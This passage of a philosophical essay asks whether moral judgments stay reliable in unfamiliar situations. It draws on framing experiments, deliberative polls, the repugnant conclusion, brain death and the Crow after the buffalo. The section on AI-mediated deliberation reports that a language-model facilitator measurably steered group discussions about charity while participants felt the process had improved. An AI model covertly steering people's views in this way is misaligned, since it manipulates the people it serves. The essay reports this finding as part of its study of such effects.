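Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly better results for the experts. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one case, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. It made a clear difference to laypeople, but not to philosophers, whether the question was if he should save the five or if he should kill the fisherman. The wording of a disaster like the one above still swayed both groups, and the overall difference between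 the groups could have been due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody could have predicted without experiments which effects philosophers would resist.

A minute and a half alone with a questionnaire is very little deliberation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, would have changed her verdict if the cases had come in a different order. Her opinion came from years of writing and argument, which no experiment has reproduced.

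### How much of a verdict depends on the frame

Framing effects can be real and still leave most judgments unchanged. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, suggests a simple way to measure this. If 88 percent of people give an answer under one framing and 66 percent give it under another, then about 22 percent would have answered differently under the other framing. Across the studies she collected, she found that on average 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same if the framing had changed.

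The first row of the table comes from a 1996 study in her collection, in which a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The other rows come from applying her method to the 2015 results. In Drop, the agent opens a trapdoor under the man instead of pushing him.

| Answer | Irrelevant difference | Share giving the answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend about the car is worse than lying to a stranger | Which case came first | 88% or 66% | 22 points |
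| Push and Switch are morally equal | Which case came first | 45% or 24% | 21 points |
| Drop and Switch are morally equal | Which case came first | 70% or 46% | 24 points |
| Take the gamble (philosophers) | Deaths or lives saved | 79% or 32% | 47 points |
| Take the gamble (other academics) | Deaths or lives saved | 83% or 43% | 40 points |

Selling a used car is a very ordinary moral situation, yet the order in which people see the cases affects their judgments about it as much as it does in the trolley cases. This counts against the idea that judgments about unusual cases are especially unstable. Responses to the disaster case are less stable, but Demaree-Cotton leaves out studies like it because they ask people to choose a policy, not to judge whether an act is right.

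Demaree-Cotton's method probably understates how many verdicts depend on framing. If a change of framing switches some people from yes to no and others from no to yes, the switches cancel out, and the method measures only the net change. Real situations may also contain several irrelevant features at once. If each of three features had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding someone's verdict, only 0.8³, or 51 percent, of verdicts would be unaffected by all three. Demaree-Cotton replies to this worry that nobody has measured how such effects combine.

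She also cites a review of framing studies outside ethics, which found smaller effects when people held strong attitudes or had a personal stake in the outcome. People rarely have strong attitudes about something they have just heard of, so this is some reason to expect more instability in new cases, at least at first. The construction reply and the crash claim are both consistent with that, but they differ on what happens after people have talked it over.

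### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss an issue in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the original questions again.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine such polls, covering thirteen issues, to test whether discussion gives people's preferences more structure. Without structure, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, most voters would rather have another.

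This can't happen if all the voters can place the options on one line and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. For power stations, the line might run from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive: coal, gas, wind. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal third fits the line, as does someone with the opposite ranking. Someone who ranks wind first, coal second and gas last does not. List and colleagues measure structure as

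S = m / n

where n is the number of participants and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings all fit the same line. S cannot fall below about 0.67 with three options or 0.33 with four, unless some people rank options as equal.

Across the thirteen issues, S rose by 0.10 on average. It rose most, by 0.14, for issues the public had hardly thought about, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. For three well-known issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it did not rise on average. The table shows five of the issues. It also shows agreement on a first choice, which List and colleagues calculate with the same sum of squares as the agreement score used earlier.

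| Issue | Options | Structure before and after | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply, Texas (one of six polls) | 4 | 0.39, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.34 |
| Sharing property taxes between towns, New Haven | 4 | 0.52, 0.80 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| Expanding the airport, New Haven | 3 | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.39, 0.48 |
| British monarchy | 3 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.49 |

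Agreement rose in only four of the thirteen cases and fell slightly on average. In the Texas poll shown in the table, 68 percent of those who gave a first choice initially wanted new wind or solar power. After the weekend, only 16 percent did, while 47 percent preferred conservation and 30 percent preferred new fossil fuel plants. The initial agreement had been shallow, and learning about the alternatives reduced it. A researcher who measured only agreement would have called this a failure, though the participants understood their disagreement better than before.

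Learning appears to matter. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, S rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.05 among those who knew less. People who were only copying politicians they liked would not have needed to learn much. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. Structure on the tax question rose mostly around the time each half discussed it, so the discussion itself probably caused the change.

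These results are the best experimental evidence for the construction reply. People who arrived with few settled preferences on an obscure issue left with preferences that fitted together better, without having to agree with each other. But structure is another kind of coherence, and coherence can form around an arbitrary starting point. The briefing papers in Texas discussed cost and the environment. Different papers might have led participants to arrange the same options along a different line, a possibility List and colleagues did not test.

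### AI as mediator and as substitute

Language models now help people deliberate. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in Britain and described in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, a model drafts a statement for the whole group, the participants criticise it, and the model revises it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, and left groups less divided than before. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first drafts, even though the first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size and the revised ones gave the minority too much weight.

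Like the social security numbers, an AI facilitator may change people's values without making those values feel any less like their own. In the two experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed by text how to divide real money among charities. Participants thought a language model facilitator improved the process, but it also measurably steered the discussions and did not make participation more equal.

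*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is more encouraging. Some participants reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion, and others prepared in different ways. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in every condition, which suggests that the AI did not push people towards a particular answer. Discussion also brought the most extreme members of each group closer together, most of all among those the AI had guided. They may have understood each other better, or the AI may have led them all to think about the issue in similar terms. Running the experiment with several AI guides would help distinguish between these explanations.

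All these systems still require people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) instead gives people AI representatives that deliberate for them, and argues that human attention is now the bottleneck because an AI mediator can already combine thousands of opinions. If the representatives were accurate, researchers could run the same debate thousands of times with the arguments in different orders and measure path dependence directly. They could also simulate something like Ord's long reflection in an afternoon.

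Nobody has shown that such representatives are accurate enough. The simulated Koreans and the groups of models that discussed the card puzzle were both poor imitations of real people. Researchers can correct such errors when they have human answers to compare with. They have no such answers for questions about divided heirs or adjustable guilt, and a model that imitates people well on familiar questions may fail on these for the same reason Dai expects people to fail.

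Simulations are still useful for finding things to test. If reversing the order of two arguments changes the verdicts of most simulated groups, researchers can try the same reversal on people. Models can also supply counterexamples that participants have missed. But a simulated person who approves of a rule has not lived under it, so the approval shows at most what the model predicts people would say.

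### The gap between the experiments and the dispute

Each of these studies tests only part of the construction reply's prediction that deliberation will stabilise verdicts where acquaintance can't. Acquaintance didn't help with the noise, but nobody asked those participants to deliberate. Brief private reflection failed to stabilise the trolley verdicts. A weekend of discussion gave structure to opinions on electricity, but the deliberative polls did not measure whether the order of arguments still affected people at the end.

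These experiments also don't show the lasting excess of failures that the crash claim predicts. Judgments about keyboards and used cars were about as unstable as judgments about odd noises and runaway boxcars, which counts against the idea that any departure from ordinary life makes values unreliable. This is only weak evidence against Bakker or Dai, because most of these cases are only mildly new. People had no price for the noise, but they knew what an unpleasant noise was, and Texans who had never thought about power stations understood bills and dirty air. The experiments on the fishing hook and the experience machine have similar limits. None of the experiments tests the radical cases in dispute, in which people can divide, copy minds or adjust their own guilt.

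A deliberative poll could test the crash claim more directly by asking real people the inheritance questions from the invented study and giving half of them the briefing papers in reverse order. If the order still affected answers about the divided heir much more than answers about the caring child at the end of the weekend, this would be the first direct experimental support for the claim.

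## Cases where accepted principles contradict one another

Nobody can yet run an experiment on people who divide, but anyone can check on paper whether familiar principles would still be consistent if they did. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to sell its park, and 600 of them oppose the sale. The day before the vote, one of the 400 supporters makes 300 copies of herself, all conscious adults with her memories and opinions. Most people would probably accept these three principles:

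- Each person has one vote.
- Each copy is a person.
- Nobody may gain power by copying themselves.

If every copy votes, the sale goes through by 700 votes to 600, and one woman has reversed the result by copying herself. To prevent this, the town has to give her and her copies a single vote between them. Then either each of them has 1/301 of a vote, or 300 of them have none. Once the copies exist, the town can keep any two of the three principles, but not all three.

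Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, applies his point that individual rights assume separate people to conscious AI persons, who might be much easier to copy than humans. Giving up any of the three principles has a cost:

| Principle given up | New rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has one vote | Copies share the original's vote | After twenty years of separate jobs, friends and opinions, 301 people still share one vote |
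| Each copy is a person | Copies have no rights | Someone who hates housework can make a duplicate and force her to do it |
| Nobody may gain power by copying themselves | Every copy votes | Whoever can afford the most copies wins |

Schwitzgebel considers several compromises in *New in Draft*, an excerpt from the same work. The town could make copies wait before they vote, but eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are already adult. Seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, would only delay the trouble by a few elections. If the law limited each AI person to one division a year, their number could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. The same difficulty affects the census, healthcare and unemployment benefits.

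Parents also add voters to the population, and nobody calls it cheating. But raising a child is expensive and takes eighteen years, and the child may vote against its parents. Because nobody could copy an adult, people have been able to hold all three principles without having to find out whether the principles were compatible.

It may even be impossible to count the copies. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) argues for the claim in its title, which would make "one person, one vote" hard to apply to copies that have partly merged. Abandoning individual rights and maximising the total benefit to everyone doesn't help either. Schwitzgebel pairs the dividing voters with "utility monsters", beings who gain so much from harming others that maximising the total would favour the harm.

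### Agreement in ordinary cases

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the comparison of Finland and Costa Rica to lead up to a general argument about morality. Two measures can agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about who ranks highest. For example, people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

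Alexander thinks moral theories agree about ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who lives by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Their theories agree here because people judge a theory plausible when it fits the ordinary cases they already agree on. But if each could remake the universe according to their theory, the utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, the believer might spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower might turn everyone into a libertarian. Each outcome would appal followers of the other theories. Alexander compares the theories to railway lines that share a track through several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map.

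The same split can occur within one person. Someone who has always followed several principles without distinguishing them will feel, when those principles conflict, that every option violates one of them. In Alexander's example, maximising welfare works well as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, one version of the theory favours creating as many happy people as possible and another favours having no people at all, and Alexander finds both outcomes awful.

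More thought might lead people to agree again. In another essay, Carlsmith calls this idea a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He points out that utilitarians who want to maximise happiness and those who want only to minimise suffering often read the same blogs and think in similar ways. Yet with unlimited power, the first group would aim for a universe full of bliss and the second for an empty one.

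A commenter called Paul drew a different conclusion from Alexander's horror at both options. Paul argued that without a real moral system for such cases, Alexander would shrug and accept whichever option he thought of first. Paul reasoned that Alexander's disgust must come from somewhere, so he must have such a system.

Another commenter, gjm, replied that an immediate reaction is not yet a moral judgment. People may recoil more from killing cute animals than ugly ones, then decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. On some questions they might have strong reactions but no considered view, or a view that would have been different in another mood. Paul answered that a very complicated system is still a system. He later suggested that if someone never reaches a verdict, however long they think, their actual judgment is that the options are incomparable. gjm considered this just another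 way of saying that they have no preference.

Paul may well be right that a system exists, but it need not contain an acceptable answer. An alarm that rings whenever a room is warmer than 18 degrees or colder than 20 follows a definite rule, yet it rings at every temperature. Horror at every option could likewise come from a clear set of principles that no option satisfies. If gjm is right about moods, the same person would reach different verdicts on different days, which researchers could detect by testing for path dependence.

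### Adding people who are glad to be alive

The best-known contradiction of this kind concerns how many people there should be. The philosopher Derek Parfit made it famous in 1984, and the version here is similar to his. A number represents each person's welfare, and a number above zero means that the life is worth living for that person.

| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
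|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Going from A to A+ adds 100 people who are glad to be alive and harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. B has as many people as A+, but its total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off, so B seems better than A+. It appears to follow that B is better than A, although everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

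Many people could accept that, but the argument can be repeated. Add 200 people at 3.2 to population B, then level everyone at 6.4, and so on. After k rounds:

number of people = 100 × 2ᵏ

welfare of each = 10 × 0.8ᵏ

After ten rounds there are 102,400 people with a welfare of about 1.1. After twenty there are about 105 million at 0.12, and every round seemed to be an improvement. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living, which he imagined as lives of potatoes and Muzak.

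Formulas that avoid this conclusion are easy to invent, but Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, finds serious faults in several of them. The simplest ranks populations by average welfare. If we start with population A and add the 100 people at 4, the average falls to 7. If we instead add ten people in agony, at −10, it falls only to about 8.2. The formula therefore ranks creating ten people in agony above creating 100 people with decent lives, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion.

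Another formula subtracts a fixed amount, say 5, from each person's welfare before adding the results, so that only fairly good lives improve the world. Population A then scores 500. Adding the 100 people at 4 lowers the score to 400, but adding five people at −10 lowers it only to 425, so this formula has the same fault. A third formula, devised by the philosopher Theodore Sider, gives the most weight to the best-off people. It can rank an unequal population above an equal population of the same size with higher average welfare, and Sider rejected it for favouring inequality.

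### Six conditions that no ranking can meet

A cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Arrhenius proved in the same paper that no complete ranking of populations by welfare alone can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better. |
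| Addition | If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still. |
| Limited priority | Adding enough excellent lives together with one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of lives that are all barely worth living. |
| No repugnant conclusion | Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. |
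| No sadism | Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones. |
| No preference for inequality | An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. |

The proof compares two populations, Happy and Huge. Happy consists of very happy people and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing. Huge has far more people, who all have the same life, barely worth living.

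Huge turns out to be at least as good as Happy. If we replace the one bad life in Happy with an enormous number of lives barely worth living, the result is no worse, by the no-sadism condition. If we then make everyone equal and raise the average slightly, we get Huge, which is no worse than that result, by the condition on inequality.

But the principles also imply that Happy is better than Huge. Suppose that the bad life and some of the happy people in Happy are replaced with an equal number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Limited priority implies that this is no improvement. Suppose that those newcomers are then replaced with many more people who are slightly worse off, until the population is as large as Huge. Arrhenius uses the addition condition and the bans on inequality and the repugnant conclusion to show that this is no improvement either. Everyone in the resulting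 population is better off than everyone in Huge, so by dominance it is better than Huge, and Happy must be better than Huge too. No ranking can place Huge below Happy and also level with or above it.

Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can avoid the contradiction in this proof. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved another theorem, which replaces the ban on that conclusion with a ban on a worse one. A population with a billion people in torment at −100 and 201 billion at 1 has a higher total than a billion people at 100, by 101 billion to 100 billion. Arrhenius calls a preference for populations like the first the very repugnant conclusion. He concludes that "our considered moral beliefs are mutually inconsistent", and that apparently no moral theory can be justified.

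The philosophers Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson have since pointed out that Arrhenius's theorems rely on the further assumption that a finite number of small steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Anyone who thinks some goods are worth more than any quantity of lesser ones can reject this assumption, but must then accept that at least one step that looks like a small loss is an enormous one.

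### Giving up a condition

The most direct reply is to abandon one of the conditions. Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agreed that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They did not endorse the conclusion, and they disagreed about why a theory need not avoid it. Some think people cannot grasp very large numbers, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to make sense.

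Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion. He argues that the intuition against it may be distorted in several ways, and that every theory designed to avoid the conclusion has even stranger consequences. Parfit himself wrote late in life that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

This is good evidence for the construction reply. Careful people have given up a conviction that had seemed almost beyond question, and they still do ethics. But researchers who signed such a statement are hardly a random sample of philosophers, let alone of the public, and none of them has lived in the larger population. The error about large numbers would also be hard to correct through personal experience, since nobody can get to know 105 million people.

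Another reply is that some populations cannot be ranked against each other. If A and A+ are incomparable, A+ is "no worse" than A but not at least as good. B can then be better than A+ without being better than A. People already accept something similar when they choose between law and philosophy. Arrhenius objects that anyone who can compare people's welfare and ranks populations by welfare alone needs to explain why two populations would be incomparable. His 2011 theorem also holds for incomplete rankings.

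One could instead allow "better than" to be circular, so that B is better than A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is better than B. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be restated as claims about what people ought to do. The circle then becomes a situation in which every available act is forbidden, which sounds much more like a crash than a circular ranking does.

### Staying near ordinary life

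A commenter under Alexander's post suggested adjusting the scales of all the theories a person takes seriously until they roughly agree about ordinary cases, then picking the option whose lowest score under any theory is highest. Suppose ending poverty scores 10 for the utilitarian, 10 for the believer and 8 for the libertarian, while a universe of blissful rats scores 1,000, −900 and −50 respectively. Ending poverty wins because its lowest score is 8, while the rat universe's is −900.

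The method is a sensible precaution against fanatics, but it lets the most pessimistic theory on the list rule out any option, and someone still has to decide which theories to include. It also protects people only while an ordinary option remains, and in the town with 300 new copies, it is too late to choose having no copies.

Another commenter refused to answer questions such as whether to kill oneself to save 1,000 babies from 1,000 years of torture. The commenter wrote that the only good answer was to "get out of Extremistan", Alexander's name for the region where the theories diverge. In the commenter's view, people should steer the world towards situations in which a moral choice is available, and move into unfamiliar situations slowly, revising old rules as they go. On this view, a moral system is incomplete without a description of the worlds in which it works.

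The advice is good, but anyone who accepts it concedes most of what Bakker and Dai claim. Following it also requires some way to stop everyone else from rushing ahead. One way to apply the advice is Schwitzgebel's suggestion that designers give AI persons humanlike ways of reproducing, with similar burdens and delays. The new persons would fit into existing elections, though they might reasonably ask why they should bear the burden of keeping human rules simple.

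There is some evidence that policy can avoid the cases where principles of population ethics conflict. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) describes a programme that educates young women in poor countries. The programme would probably raise average welfare and reduce births this century, but by limiting climate change it might allow more good lives later. If so, people who care about average welfare and people who care about total welfare should both support it, without having to settle their dispute first.

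They also prove that a ranking can avoid the repugnant conclusion and satisfy the other five conditions if those five apply only to populations below some maximum size. But the maximum may have to be very high. They use 10⁵⁸, an estimate of how many human lives a superintelligence could simulate. If an excellent life is worth 100 lives that are barely worth living, adding up welfare still ranks 10⁵⁸ barely worthwhile lives above almost 10⁵⁶ excellent ones. Arrhenius and colleagues warn that there may therefore be new impossibility theorems for populations below the maximum.

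How much protection such limits give depends on how quickly a population can grow. If each round of the mere addition argument doubles the population, ten rounds would turn 8 billion humans into about 8 trillion, and no government will face that decision soon. But a population of minds that can each copy themselves once a year could double ten times in ten years.

### What a contradiction proves

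A contradiction proves that people must give something up. This refutes the most optimistic form of the construction reply, in which a good extension preserves everything people already accept. It also limits the unfamiliarity reply, because 700 votes will still beat 600 however long the townspeople live beside the copies, although a shared vote may come to bother them less than they expected.

When accepted principles contradict one another, people may still be able to live with revising them. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem applies to ordinary elections, yet democracies have carried on, usually without most voters hearing of it. Contradictions are therefore part of the familiar baseline, like attachment to the status quo and sensitivity to the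 order of arguments.

Population ethics is better evidence for a crash than a theorem alone, because specialists have deliberated about it for decades without agreeing on a revision. Even the 29 researchers agreed mainly on what a theory doesn't have to do. But specialists have argued about abortion for at least as long, so lasting disagreement may not indicate a crash. Hardly anyone has had to act on the repugnant conclusion, so nobody knows how people would cope if they did.

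The case of the dividing voters is easier to test. In the online game from the invented study, players could live under each of the three rules in turn, or under a compromise such as a shared vote for seven years and separate votes after that. If players and outsiders still rejected every rule afterwards, and more often than they reject the rules of ordinary elections, the contradiction would have led to a crash. If most of them settled on a rule and still accepted it years later, they would have given up a principle they didn't need.

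## The historical record of moral change

Everyone lives under rules that earlier generations worked out in response to something new. Defenders of the absorption reply say that those generations usually coped. To predict that the next one will too, they need to explain why people cope. *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by the philosophers Buchanan and Powell, offers one of the most developed explanations.

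They argue against writers they call evoconservatives, who think that evolution fitted people for loyalty to small groups and that people have already extended their concern for outsiders about as far as they can.

### Armour for water fleas

Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders develops much as armour does in some species of water flea. These fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where there is danger. On their account, people who grow up with signs that other groups may attack them, take their food or infect them acquire an exclusive morality, which keeps most moral concern within the group. Where those signs are missing, people can develop a more inclusive morality, and there are many degrees between the two.

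Hunter-gatherers trade, intermarry and form alliances with their neighbours, which would be very difficult if hostility were fixed. Chimpanzees compete for scattered food and often kill members of other groups, while bonobos have plenty of food and are relatively peaceful. This comparison links scarcity to violence, but it is weaker evidence than the hunter-gatherers' behaviour. Bonobos seem to have evolved their peacefulness after they separated from chimpanzees, so the comparison doesn't show one species adjusting to different conditions. Buchanan and Powell add that their case does not depend on evolution having favoured this flexibility. People only need to be capable of inclusive morality in some circumstances, however they acquired that capacity.

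In Buchanan and Powell's account, inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the insecurity of early human life. They expect people to become less inclusive if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. Powerful people may have an interest in spreading that belief when it is false.

Such a false alarm is close to what Bakker means by a broken cue. A rumour about foreigners can make people as hostile as a real raid would, and most of them have no way to check it. The flexibility that lets morality improve therefore also allows it to fail. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to their opponents, since a morality that needs favourable conditions is unrealistic where it matters. Buchanan and Powell's account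 gives skeptics a reason to expect a safe, prosperous society to cope with new kinds of outsider, but less reason to expect this when a technology makes people poorer or more frightened.

The dial also controls only whom people care about, so someone can care equally about everyone and still not know whether a divided heir is one person or two. Buchanan and Powell write that nobody can yet know how far evolution's "leash" will stretch.

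### A heartbeat without a brain

Doctors have had to settle one question of this kind. Until the 1950s, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody needed to know which one determined whether the person was dead. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for breathing and heartbeat to continue after brain function had stopped. In 1959 two French neurologists, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described 23 patients whose hearts were beating although their brains had apparently stopped working for good. The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made the question urgent, because a surgeon needs a heart in good condition but may not kill someone to get it.

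In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed that doctors could declare a patient dead if the patient was unresponsive, did not move, had no reflexes and could not breathe without a ventilator. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedatives, which can produce the same signs. The committee said the change was needed because patients who would never wake were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and because the existing criteria for death could cause controversy over transplants.

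Kansas passed the first American law recognising the new criterion in 1970. In 1981 a presidential commission backed a model law under which a person is dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of their entire brain have. Most states adopted it, and the others accept brain death in some form. Britain requires only the permanent loss of brainstem function.

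The change in the definition of death was partly based on a discovery. Doctors found that patients who met the criteria in properly conducted tests never woke or breathed unaided again, and a single recovery would have been evidence against this finding. But no test could have shown that these patients were dead rather than dying or permanently unconscious. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* openly recommended such a coma as a new criterion for death, and the reasons it gave were about the consequences of adopting it.

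The 1981 commission tried to base the rule on biology, arguing that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism. The neurologist Alan Shewmon, who had once accepted brain death, published evidence against this in 1998. He had collected about 175 cases in which the body survived for at least a week after the diagnosis, including one that lasted more than fourteen years. In 2008 another presidential council accepted that the old argument had failed but still defended the rule. It argued instead that a living organism must have some drive of its own to act on the world, as it does when it breathes.

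A rule that people keep after its justification no longer holds may be arbitrary, like the starting prices in the noise experiments. Or perhaps people accepted brain death all along because they thought someone who will never be conscious again has lost what matters. But hardly anyone would be willing to bury a patient in a permanent vegetative state who has no detectable awareness but still breathes without a machine. So the second explanation does not fit what people are prepared to do either.

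Some people have never accepted the rule that brain death counts as death. A 1991 New Jersey law lets patients refuse it on religious grounds. In December 2013, California doctors declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law treated her as alive until 2018. Japan's 1997 transplant law recognised brain death only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs, and its parliament loosened that condition in 2009. American lawyers revising the model law on death gave up in 2023 because they could not agree.

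Brain death is still a good case for the absorption reply. Two generations of doctors and families have lived with the rule, most of them seem to accept it, and places where people disagree have found ways to accommodate those who reject it. The shock was also mild, because few families ever faced the question, nobody deciding it had an altered mind, and everyone already agreed that killing patients for their organs was wrong.

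### How technology changes morality

The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra describes most everyday morality as routine that people notice only when something interrupts it, often a new technology. In 2023, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra distinguished six ways in which technology changes what people believe and do. All six apply to ventilators and transplants.

| What technology can do | Ventilators and transplants |
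|---|---|
| Add an option | Doctors can keep a heart beating for weeks, so stopping becomes a decision. |
| Change the cost of a choice | Waiting for the heart to stop now takes up an intensive care bed. |
| Make a new relationship possible | A family can meet the stranger who has their son's heart. |
| Change what people expect of each other | Hospitals ask grieving relatives what the patient would have wanted. |
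| Shift power | Doctors with a set of tests decide when death occurred, although the relatives can see the patient's chest moving. |
| Change how things look | A warm body seems to be asleep, and a flat line on a monitor makes it seem dead. |

Any of the six can also make morality worse. After Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793, planters could profitably grow cotton across much of the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Defenders of slavery who had once called it a necessary evil increasingly described it as good for everyone, including the enslaved. Southern society adapted to the cotton gin, but the result should not count as a moral success. It is hardly a failure specific to unfamiliar situations either, since slavery was already thousands of years old.

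Even a change that ends well can do harm along the way. The philosopher Philip Nickel argued in 2020 that technological disruption can harm people by leaving them uncertain about what they owe one another, and applied the idea to ventilators and transplants. In the 1960s, a doctor who switched off a ventilator could not be sure whether this killed the patient, let the patient die, or did neither. On a milder version of Nickel's account, the uncertainty does no harm if the innovation turns out for the best, or if people are uncertain because they are thinking carefully. Skeptics tend to judge a case by the rule people finally adopted, but Nickel's argument is a reason to also record how long people went without a settled rule and who suffered in the meantime.

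### The Crow after the buffalo

*Radical Hope* (Lear, 2006) examines what happened to the values of the Crow, a people of the northern Plains, when almost everything that gave their lives a purpose disappeared within a few years. A Crow warrior won the highest honour by "counting coups". In one form of this, he planted a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and had to hold that ground or die. The stick marked the boundary of a territory that moved as the Crow followed the buffalo. By the late nineteenth century the herds had gone, the Crow were living on a reservation and war between tribes had ended. A man could still plant a stick in the ground, but he no longer had a boundary to defend against an enemy.

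Lear's book, as retold in the New York Review of Books, distinguishes being unable to get a buffalo burger because the last buffalo has died from being unable even to order one because there are no restaurants. The second is closer to what happened to the Crow, and one Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." The loss affected far more than fighting. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, and the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. A violinist in a world without concerts could still be a parent, a churchgoer or an activist, whereas even a Crow father had been supposed to bring up warriors.

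This fits the definition of a crash region only in part. Once there were no enemies, counting coups no longer seemed to apply, just as kindness doesn't apply to prime numbers. Courage still seemed to apply, but nobody knew what a courageous person should now do.

The Crow found an answer in their own tradition. At nine, Plenty Coups, later their chief, went into the woods to seek a vision and dreamt of a storm that felled every tree but one. That tree was home to a chickadee, a small bird that the Crow admired for listening to others and learning from them. Shuvera (2017) relates in *The Chickadee Dream* that the elders took this to mean that white people would take over the country, and that the Crow might keep their land if they listened as the chickadee does. Plenty Coups used the dream to redefine courage as facing an unknown future without illusions. Lear calls this a "thinner" idea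 of courage, because it no longer depends on a battlefield.

Plenty Coups led the Crow into farming and allied them with the United States against their old enemies, though he never trusted the government. He urged young people to go to university so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. Early in the twentieth century, he took delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep some of their land. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, considered such cooperation dishonourable. The Crow now have about 2.3 million of the more than 38 million acres that an 1851 treaty recognised as theirs.

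Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". Much of Lear's interpretation depends on this remark, which he takes to mean that nothing could count as an event any more, because the ideas that gave events their meaning had gone. But Plenty Coups went on to say that there was little singing anywhere, and that his listener knew that part of his life as well as he did. A grieving old man might say the same because he didn't want to talk about that time. David Toole notes that Plenty Coups told his story through a translator, only a few years before he died in 1932, so these four English words are weak evidence for a theory.

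In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus says that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. Only the second would be a failure of values. People whose house burns down can no longer live in it, but they still know what a home is. In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear answers that the breakdown was in practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one treats the problem as theoretical. An old warrior could still explain what counting coups had been, but he could no longer use it to decide what to do that day.

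### Horses and reservations

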